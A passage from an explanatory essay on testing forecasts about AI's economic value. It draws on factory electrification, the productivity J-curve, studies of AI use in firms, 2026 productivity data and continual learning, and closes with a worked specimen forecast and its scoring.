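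Many customers could have left even with retention at 900%. Retention would be the same if nine customers in ten left and the tenth spent 90 times as much as before. Anthropic's revenue is less concentrated than that. Its five largest customers supplied about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and the 11,900 or so that each spent at least $100,000 in a year supplied 74%. The share of customers who stopped paying would be a better test.

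Continued payment also shows only that buyers expect the product to be worth at least its price. A firm that pays $1 million a year for coding agents may get $1.1 million or $20 million of value from them. If competition halves the price, the firm's net gain rises by $500,000, while the seller's revenue from the firm falls by the same amount.

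## Electric motors and AI: why productivity statistics lag

If firms get much more from coding agents than they pay for them, they should be producing more per hour of work, and this should eventually show up in national statistics. With earlier technologies, this took decades. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990 that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. A diffusion lag, the delay between a technology's availability and its effective use across an economy, could hide a real jump in AI's usefulness for years. People could also wrongly cite this lag to explain missing productivity gains when no such jump had happened.

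### From line shafts to individual motors

David dated Edison's first central power stations, in New York and London, to 1881. By the turn of the century, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates Edison's first sale of power to 1882 and the first electric motor in a factory to about 1883. The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing with a 1919 share from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

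| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour (1899 = 100) | Yearly growth over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 5.6% |

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

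The owners of the first electric factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. "Unit drive" gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but group drive remained common until the 1920s.

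Unit drive saved energy, but this reduced costs only slightly, because driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs. Factories benefited more because managers could place machines in the order the work was done, run cranes where the shafts had been, and change one department without stopping the others. Manufacturers often reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

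The new layout worked best in a light, single-storey building, and few owners would abandon a serviceable factory to get one. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, they could design them around the motor. An analyst would measure a lag of about 36 years before the productivity surge if the motor counted as the capability, but almost none if the redesigned factory did.

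### Other causes and shorter lags

The electric share of factory power rose by about as much between 1909 and 1919 as in the next decade, but output per hour grew about five times as fast in the second period. The spread of motors alone therefore doesn't predict the surge in productivity. David's explanation is that most of the early motors went into factories with old layouts.

But better layouts probably don't explain the whole surge. By 1929, output per hour was 54% higher than it would have been at the previous decade's growth rate. Even if every factory in the country had gained 30% from unit drive in those ten years, surely an overestimate, much of that increase would remain unexplained.

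David and Wright also credit the labour market. The First World War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Firms hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. Ford's assembly methods were spreading at the same time. The best evidence for electricity's own contribution is that industries that electrified more also got more output per unit of capital, though they may have electrified because they were building new plants anyway.

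More recent work questions whether firms were slow. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied industries in large American cities between 1890 and 1940. Utilities could not at first send power cheaply over long distances, so factories near hydroelectric plants had an advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power. Within 70 km of a plant, productivity in these industries had already begun to rise relative to other industries by 1900. By 1920, this relative gain was about 10% larger near the plants than farther away. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the power-intensive industries near the plants were also using more capital and a different mix of workers, so they had reorganized quickly.

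When Fiszbein and colleagues compared only industries, ignoring location, they found the familiar long lag again. So electricity's effects were slow nationally but fast wherever power was cheap. Evidence from individual factories also suggests that electricity had an effect before the 1920s surge was over. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* followed manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity relative to those that didn't.

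The two accounts have different implications for AI. In David's account, the technology was ready, but firms took decades to rebuild around it. If AI is in that position, productivity should rise as firms reorganize, even if the models stop improving. In the account of Fiszbein and colleagues, most factories were right to wait because electricity was not yet worth its cost to them. If the same is true of AI, productivity will rise only when models become better or cheaper for the firms that have held back.

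### The productivity J-curve

A lag can also come from the way statisticians measure output. When employees spend a month learning a new system, cleaning up data or redesigning a process, they build something the firm may use for years. National accounts usually record their wages and hours but not what they built. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this makes measured productivity too low while firms build these assets and too high once they use them. A chart of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

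The usual growth-accounting equation is:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much an economy produces from a given amount of capital and labour. The weight α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. With α at one third, if output and capital both grow by 3% and hours worked don't change, TFP grows by 2%.

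To see the error, suppose that recorded capital and labour are constant, so recorded TFP growth equals the growth of recorded output, *gY*. Let *s* be unrecorded investment as a share of everything the economy really produces, and *gI* its growth rate. The stock of unrecorded assets grows at *gU* and earns a share *c* of income. A complete account adds the investment to output and the assets to inputs:

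true TFP growth = (1 − s) × gY + s × gI − c × gU

Subtracting *gY* gives the error in the official figure:

true growth − recorded growth = s × (gI − gY) − c × gU

Early on, the first term is larger. If unrecorded investment is 5% of total output and grows by 30% while recorded output grows by 2%, the first term is 1.4 percentage points. If the assets earn 4% of income and grow by 10%, the second term is 0.4 points, so the official figure is 1 point too low. Later, unrecorded investment grows only as fast as recorded output, so the first term is zero. If the assets now earn 8% of income and still grow by 10%, the official figure is 0.8 points too high.

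The same thing happens in a hypothetical firm with 100 workers, each of whom normally produces one unit a year. In the first year, ten workers stop producing to reorganize the firm for AI, so output falls to 90 units. In the second, they return to their old work, and the firm produces 112 units while using up the asset the reorganization created.

| | Before | Investment year | Harvest year |
|---|---|---|---|
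| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded output | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| Unrecorded asset built | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Unrecorded asset used up | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Recorded productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

True productivity here is recorded output plus the asset built, divided by workers plus the asset used up. Official productivity falls 10% and then rises 24%, although the firm's real efficiency barely changed. Over the two years combined, the errors cancel and both measures improve by about 1%. The J-curve can therefore delay when a gain appears in the statistics, but it can't keep the gain out of them permanently.

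Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level if unrecorded assets connected with computer hardware and software are counted. If that gap had built up evenly over 25 years, official TFP growth would have been about 0.6 percentage points a year too low, a substantial error when TFP often grows by only one or two percent a year. The estimate depends on inferring the size of assets that nobody recorded.

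The calculation also assumes that the assets are worth something. If the ten workers had spent their year on a system that nobody used, the firm would have built nothing of value and its true productivity would have been 0.90. During the investment year, the productivity figures are the same whether a firm is preparing for a boom or wasting its money.

### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve inside firms. They worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, when factory AI meant tools such as software that spots defects in photographs. Plants that used AI more were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use (a typical difference between plants) was associated with 1.33% lower TFP, after controlling for size, industry, management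 and other technology.

A second method gave an estimated loss of about 44%. This estimate covers only plants that used AI more because their managers did not see a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. These plants made up about 3% of the sample and were much less likely than average to have digitized their operations heavily, so the figure is weak evidence about a typical factory. The estimate is also valid only if knowing about AI has no other connection with how well a plant runs. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks that support this assumption, but no test can prove it. When they followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017 instead, the loss was around 2%.

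Later results were better. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker than other firms. Among younger plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity over the four years, while older firms gained less.

These gains leave out firms that closed. Suppose ten firms of equal size adopt AI, three close, and the other seven each grow by 10%. A study of the survivors would show 10% growth, although the ten firms' combined output has fallen by 23%. We would need to know how many adopters closed, and how many similar firms closed without adopting AI, to tell whether the initial losses were a good investment on average.

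The early losses also seem to have been at least partly real, not just an accounting error. Plants that took up AI built up stocks of unfinished goods, and older plants dropped management practices that had worked well, such as making sure ordinary employees knew the production targets. Dropping these practices explains roughly half of the older plants' productivity loss. In the firm of 100 workers, by contrast, true productivity never fell. A real loss like this leaves no hidden asset, and it reverses only if managers restore the practices they dropped or find better ones.

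Measuring plants individually may miss some of AI's benefit. In firms that used AI at some sites, the second method suggests that labour productivity was about 40% higher at the sites without it. That estimate is as uncertain as the 44% loss, but it is a reason to measure whole firms when possible.

### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

The best evidence on generative AI and pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of everyone's earnings and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations where chatbots should help, including software development, accounting, teaching and customer support. They then compared how earnings and hours had changed since before ChatGPT for workers who used chatbots and workers who didn't.

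Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the two groups' earnings and hours had changed by the same amount, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. This was true even for daily users, people who reported large benefits, and people whose employers had invested in chatbots. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

The work itself had changed more. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 19% reported saving over an hour a day. About 17% of users whose employers took at least one of these steps had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% of users whose employers did nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as a sign of the early phase of a J-curve, when there is a lot of investment but no hard results yet.

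That reading is plausible, but the data would look the same if chatbots were not very valuable, or if they were valuable in ways that pay doesn't reflect. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their recorded hours would not fall. Their employers might keep any extra profit or pass it on to customers. A direct test would need data on firms' output, but the company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022.

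The one sign of future gains was among workers who changed occupation. Chatbot users were more likely to have done so, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But too few had moved to affect average earnings, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

Other 2026 research on firms found similar results. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a study by Yotzov and colleagues in which most firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker. Managers' impressions may be as unreliable as those of METR's developers, but Chen and Stratton measured finished work and also found no significant rise. Their data end in March 2026, so they cover only the first months of the more reliable agents. Given the code-review bottleneck they found, the J-curve predicts that firms that redesign their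 reviews will start finishing more work before others do.

### American productivity and jobs in 2026

American output per hour, outside farming and government, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The increase over the whole year was smaller, at 2.1%, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. An annual rate of 3.6% means a rise of about 0.9% in the quarter, so the other three quarters together contributed about 1.2%, an annual rate of 1.6%. One strong quarter after three modest ones is weak evidence of a new trend, particularly as the bureau often revises its figures.

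AI is one possible explanation for the strong quarter. If AI users do a quarter of all work, save 5% of their time and use all the saved time productively, output per hour rises by about 1.3%. Spread over three years, that adds 0.4 points a year to growth. That would be a worthwhile contribution, but it would probably need to be several times larger to explain the difference between 1.6% and 3.6% growth.

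Spending on equipment is another candidate. Output per hour grows for two reasons:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + α × growth in capital per hour

If building data centres and other investment raises capital per hour by 3%, and α is a third, output per hour rises by 1% even if firms get no better at using AI. To remove this effect, analysts need TFP figures, which take much longer to appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 until November 2026.

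Average output per worker can also rise because the mix of workers changes. Suppose nine workers produce 100 units each and a tenth, who is still learning the job, produces 50. If the firm stops employing beginners, its average rises from 95 to 100, a gain of about 5%, although no one produces more. Rising sales can also lift the average, because a firm may get more from its existing staff before it hires.

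Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the same quarter. This fits the view that AI mainly helps with office work, but weak factory orders could also explain it. It would be better to check whether output per hour grew most in the service industries that use AI most, and whether those industries were already growing faster before they used it.

Employment is an even less direct measure of usefulness, since higher productivity can create or destroy jobs. When cheap electricity raised productivity in American cities, Fiszbein and colleagues found that employment grew in local industries made up of small firms but not in those made up of large ones. They suggest that the large firms, facing less competition, raised profit margins instead of output.

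Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations in the United States had fallen sharply since 2022. This doesn't prove that AI can already do their jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Something other than AI may be reducing entry-level hiring in these occupations, at least in Denmark up to the end of 2024. However, the comparison can't rule out an indirect effect, in which firms that use AI take business from others, which then hire fewer people.

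National statistics are a useful test of a forecast only when the predicted effect is large enough to show up in them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist, expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years, which is too small to detect in quarterly data. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Ordinary employment figures would be enough to refute that forecast.

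### How a jump becomes a slope

Even a capability that arrives in a single day will reach the national figures gradually, because firms adopt it at different times. A common description of adoption is a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off:

share of firms using it = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4.4 × (t − m) ÷ T))

*m* is the time when half of firms use the capability, and *T* is the number of years the capability takes to spread from 10% of firms to 90%. With *m* at 1919 and *T* at 31 years, the curve gives electric shares of 6%, 20%, 50% and 80% for the four years in the electrification table, close to the actual shares.

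Now suppose an AI capability raises output per hour by 20% in any firm that has reorganized for it. It reaches 10% of firms after two years and 90% after twelve. The last column assumes that each firm gives up 30% of one year's output to reorganize, and that the statistics don't count this as investment.

| Years since arrival | Share of firms using it | National gain, no cost | National gain recorded, with the cost |
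|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 21% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 39% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 61% | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 79% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 12 | 90% | 18.0% | 16.6% |

Each firm's productivity jumps to a new level. In the national data, these jumps look like faster growth that lasts about a decade and then fades. An analyst who checks after two years finds a gain of 1 or 2%, which could easily be an ordinary fluctuation.

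Including the cost makes the recorded gain smaller but never negative. National productivity would fall at first only if reorganizing cost each firm about 60% of a year's output. Because firms adopt at different times, their early losses are spread over many years, as are their gains, so a J-curve that is obvious inside firms may appear in national statistics only as a longer delay before productivity rises.

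The logistic curve also shows how long a lag has to be to hide a jump. At its steepest, adoption rises by about 1.1 ÷ *T* a year, so:

largest addition to yearly growth = 1.1 × total gain ÷ T

Suppose analysts can detect a change only if it adds at least one percentage point a year to productivity growth. They would then miss a 20% gain across the whole economy if it took more than 22 years to spread from 10% of firms to 90%. Electrification took longer. If the capability helps with only a quarter of the economy's work, the total gain is 5%, and it would go unnoticed if the same spread took more than five and a half years. If it helps only an occupation that does 2% of the work, the total gain is 0.4%, which would not show up in national figures unless almost everyone in that occupation adopted the capability within about five months.

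National productivity is therefore a poor test of a forecast about coding agents, however good the agents are, but a reasonable test of a forecast that AI will transform most office work within a few years.

### What could refute a J-curve

A forecaster whose predicted productivity jump has not appeared can always reply that firms are still adjusting. With electrification, 37 years passed between the first sale of power and the productivity surge, which seems to justify a wait so long that the forecast can hardly fail. But analysts can check several of the J-curve's predictions much sooner.

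Hidden investment can explain the lag in productivity statistics only if it is large. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, unrecorded investment must rise each year by about 1% of output. After three years, firms would be devoting 3% of their output to it. If most of that is staff time, the average employee would be spending 72 minutes of a 40-hour week on training, data preparation and reorganization, beyond what they did before. A survey of how people spend their working time could detect or rule out an amount that large. The Danish results confirm that many employers run AI initiatives, but they don't show how much staff time those initiatives take.

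The investment also can't keep gains out of the statistics indefinitely. Once it stops growing faster than output, the first term in the error equation disappears and official productivity growth should exceed the true rate. If firms' spending on reorganization levels off and no boom follows within a few years, either the assets were worth little or output figures don't capture their benefits.

Firms that reorganized first should gain first. This prediction is the most useful because it can be tested before the whole economy changes. The history of electrification supports it, since factories with early access to cheap power pulled ahead within about a decade. The evidence from AI-using manufacturers supports it in part, with the survivors growing faster over four years. The Danish workplaces that invested in chatbots show no advantage so far in pay, hours or employment, but two years may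 be too short, and none of those measures output.

Comparing firms that reorganize early with those that reorganize late could mislead, because well-run firms may both reorganize early and grow faster anyway. Researchers could compare each firm's growth with its own earlier trend. Better still, a large company could choose at random which offices to reorganize first. If those offices did no better than the rest after several years, that would be strong evidence against the J-curve, even if national productivity were rising.

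A forecast that allows for a lag should therefore give separate deadlines for firms and for the economy. For example, the forecast for firms might be that those that redesign their code reviews around agents will finish at least 20% more work per engineer within four years than similar firms that only buy the agents. Four years is how long the surviving manufacturers had to show their gains. If the four years start in early 2026, when many programmers decided that agents had become reliable, the deadline is early 2030. If the redesigned firms have not achieved that gain by then, the forecast has failed, even if many other firms have yet to reorganize.

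## Continual learning: writing a test before the capability arrives

In most of the cases so far, analysts chose a date and a measure after seeing the results. They can choose both in advance for continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience after training ends. Many people consider it AI's most important missing piece, and the version they have in mind had not arrived by December 2026.

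### Patel's claim and the replies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the claim prominent in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor would have improved with practice, but the models picked up Patel's preferences during a session and lost them when it ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong.

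The essay contains four predictions:

- If AI progress stopped completely, "<25% of white collar employment" would disappear.
- Solving continual learning will bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models".
- There is a 50% chance that by 2028 AI will do a small business's taxes "as well as a competent general manager could in a week".
- There is a 50% chance that by 2032 AI will pick up any office job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human".

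The first can't be tested, because progress did not stop. The second is the missing-piece forecast, but it has no size or deadline. The last two have dates, but they are about when capabilities will arrive rather than what will change afterwards.

Patel also expected a broken early version to come first. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. A capability that improves over five to ten years should add its value over a similar period, which is hard to reconcile with a huge discontinuity.

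One reply is that AI already has part of the capability. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models learn and adapt well within a context of a million tokens, and he has doubted that continual learning is strictly necessary. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of text a day, a million tokens hold about a month of experience, and 15 million hold 500 days. Patel objects that long sessions have to be summarized, and summaries lose information. Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the reason for it was missing from the summary.

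Frequent retraining could supply another part of continual learning. One of the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* told Patel that developers might add a training run on recent work every week, and eventually every day. This forecaster gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's own 50% date.

Greenblatt argued that the gap in learning between AI and people is one of degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Models can do the same through reinforcement learning, but current ones learn less from each example and are worse at judging their own work. Greenblatt thought that some simple additional training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that in most useful work something other than learning was holding AI back. If that is right, adding continual learning would do less than Patel expects.

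In an advertisement in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel describes a product that reads each rough cut of Patel's show, suggests edits using a file of Patel's preferences, and picks the best clips. Models had scored five out of ten on picking clips fifteen months earlier. Written notes appear to be enough for the product to do this work, though an advertisement is weak evidence and Patel still employs editors.

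### Where the capability stands in December 2026

The best test so far comes from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*. An AI system works through a series of related tasks, and the researchers compare its scores with those of the same system when it starts each task with no memory of the others. They calculate:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

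In one series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. If it needs 12 queries without memory and 9 with it, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The highest possible score is 1, so the score could have risen by at most 0.8, and the normalized gain is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. Halfway through, the researchers change the database, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

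The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in its context, captured 25.4% of the possible improvement across six such series. The same model captured 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes, and the best one gained very little on three of the six series, including one on fixing bugs in a shared codebase.

These results are already old. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only models from the spring or earlier. It had no human scores, so we can't say how far 25% is from a person's score. Anthropic has since reported some sign of progress. In June, it said that giving Claude Fable 5 a file for notes improved its play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it did for Opus 4.8. This is only one game, and the announcement doesn't include the underlying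 scores.

None of the systems Asawa and colleagues tested changes its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Methods for changing weights during use date back to at least July 2024. Researchers have mostly judged them by how well they predict text, absorb facts or learn a task from prepared training data. Those tests don't show that a model would get better at a job. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", referring to a network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a robotics model that adjusts while planning when the world doesn't behave as expected.

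Companies' statements are hard to score. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With under a month left in the year, Douglas could call the prediction right or wrong, because it doesn't specify who has to be satisfied. The home page of the company Noeri, *The plural of intelligence*, already advertises AI that "learns on the job". In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, Patel still treated the capability as yet to arrive and argued that notes passed between sessions would never be enough for whole jobs.

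Whether continual learning has arrived therefore depends on the version as well as on the definition of arrival.

| Version | First demonstration | Reliability threshold | Public availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a session | 2020, with GPT-3 | Nobody set one | 2020, for developers |
| Carrying notes or history between tasks | October 2023 for recall; June 2026 at the latest for better work | Nobody set one; best gain 25% | April 2025 at the latest, for developers |
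| Changing weights through use | July 2024 at the latest | No comparable test | Possibly November 2026, if Noeri's product does this |
| Learning a job as well as a new employee | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

The second row has two first demonstrations because remembering is easier than learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that many tests give a system a history and ask questions about it. A good score shows that the system can find information, but not that it learned a new ability. Benchmark names can also cause confusion. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page covers a different benchmark, whose 1,899 tasks test whether a model can use unfamiliar material supplied with the question. A forecaster who wrote only "80% on CL-Bench" could end up arguing about which benchmark was meant.

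### A specimen forecast

The forecast below covers the last row of the table. Its numbers are illustrative, and a forecaster who disagrees with them should replace them before the capability arrives.

| Element | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Capability | AI does later tasks at a workplace better because of earlier ones there, by any method, without staff writing its lessons for it |
| Threshold | At least 80% of the normalized gain that new employees achieve in six months |
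| Who measures it | An independent evaluator, using unpublished tasks and a product that ordinary firms can buy |
| Arrival date | The day that product went on sale |
| Main outcome | Accepted work per hour of staff time, including time spent instructing and checking the AI |
| Comparison group | 200 of 400 teams in bookkeeping, video editing and customer support, chosen at random |
| Expected step | At least 50% more accepted work per hour than the comparison group |
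| Time allowed | The trial starts within six months of arrival, and each team has twelve months |
| Backup measures | Cost per accepted job, share of firms that renew, and output per employee across whole firms after three years |
| Expiry | If nothing passes the threshold by the end of 2032, the forecast is untested |

The threshold depends on a human score, but people can't be reset between tasks, so the evaluator could give the later tasks to a second group of new employees who haven't done the earlier ones. If this group scores 40 out of 100 and employees with six months' experience score 80, the human gain is 40 of the 60 available points, or 67%. The AI then needs a gain of 53%. If it scores 60 without its memory, it has to reach about 81 with it.

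The comparison teams keep the best version of the same model that failed the threshold test, along with notes, long contexts and any other aids. Without those aids, the trial would count benefits that firms could already get as effects of the new product. Neither group may switch to a newer base model during the year. The product will still change, though, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many existing methods of checking a model assume it stays the same. The evaluator should therefore repeat the threshold test every three months.

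A 50% step is a modest reading of "huge". If ordinary progress in AI had been raising these teams' output by 20% a year, a 50% step would equal about 2.2 years of progress at once. A forecaster who expects a tenfold gain has no reason to object to this threshold. If the teams differ from one another as much as METR's developers might, testing 400 of them would give a margin of error of roughly 13 to 15% either way, small enough to tell a 50% gain from none.

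A twelve-month deadline is generous if Patel is right that human-like AI would be easier to take on than a new employee. He calls the diffusion-lag explanation "cope" for missing capabilities. The deadline may still look short, given how long factories took to reorganize around electric motors. Someone who expects a J-curve would need a different forecast with a longer deadline.

The backup measures include cost because the product might work well but only large firms might be able to afford it. Patel estimates that running a personal set of weights for a single user might be less than a hundredth as efficient as usual, because the computers work best when they handle thousands of requests for the same model at once.

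### Three imagined results

Suppose the trial runs for two years, although the forecast is scored after one. The table shows how much more accepted work the teams with the new product do per hour than the comparison teams.

| Result | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step | 45% | 60% | 60% | Passes |
| A steady trend | 4% | 8% | 16% | Fails |
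| A delayed rise | 5% | 15% | 60% | Fails |

A step would pass the test, but it wouldn't prove Patel's larger claim. If staff do 60% more work per hour, the same work takes 37.5% fewer hours, so it would still require most of their old hours. Something besides the lack of continual learning would then be keeping AI from replacing them.

If the trend stays steady, the forecast fails, either because learning on the job matters little or because the comparison teams' notes and long contexts already supplied most of its value. The trial could distinguish between these explanations by adding a small third group whose AI keeps nothing from earlier sessions. If both main groups did far better than the third, that would suggest learning was valuable but arrived in pieces, as gradualists expect.

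The forecast fails if the rise is delayed, because it predicted an abrupt change within a year, though this is the result that would most tempt a forecaster to ask for more time. A forecast of a 50% gain within two years would have passed. The delay alone wouldn't show whether the teams needed time to reorganize, the AI needed time to learn the work, or the company had improved the product. To find out, researchers could give the product to half of the comparison teams after twelve months. If those teams gained 60% almost at once, the product had improved. If they took as long as the first group, reorganization or slow learning would be the better explanation.

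### Fixing the definition in advance

Continual learning is hard to define in advance because nobody knows what form it will take. A forecaster who defined it in 2025 as updating a model's weights would have missed an AI that learned a job from a very long context. The specimen avoids this problem by defining what the system does rather than how it does it, but it could still miss other forms. Patel expects AI companies to combine what all their copies learn. If a company retrained one shared model every night on everyone's work, the model might improve quickly at every workplace while gaining little from its own history at any of them, and the specimen's test would show almost no learning.

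AI could also become as useful as Patel expects without learning on the job. Companies are paying for training in one skill after another, from using web browsers to building financial models in Excel. If that training were enough to produce the 50% gain, the sample forecast's condition would never be met, yet the idea behind it would be wrong. The forecast should therefore also count as failed if an AI produces the gain without reaching the threshold.

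Even simple wording can be unclear. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and decided during the summer that the prediction had clearly failed. On a closer look, Cotra found the outcome more ambiguous (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

Patel's answer to such problems is that some moving of the goalposts is justified. Seeing Google's Gemini 3 in 2020 would have convinced Patel that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so there was more to the work than Patel had realized. Patel expects the same to happen again by 2030, when AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but will not have automated all knowledge work, and Patel will be naming further missing pieces.

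This is a reasonable way to learn about work, but it makes the original forecast almost impossible to refute. Anthropic and OpenAI already had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August 2026, so revenue could reach hundreds of billions by 2030 without a sudden jump. If it did, the 2025 prediction of a huge discontinuity should count as a failure, even if Patel then named another missing piece. Patel has since become more optimistic about timing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), posted on 24 November, he expects superintelligence by 2030 but still argues that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

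A forecaster can allow for surprises without leaving the definition open by naming a small panel in the forecast. The panel could accept an unexpected form of continual learning, such as retraining the shared model every night, but only before anyone has seen the effect on output. Any later change to the definition would count as a new forecast with its own date, and the old one would be scored as written.
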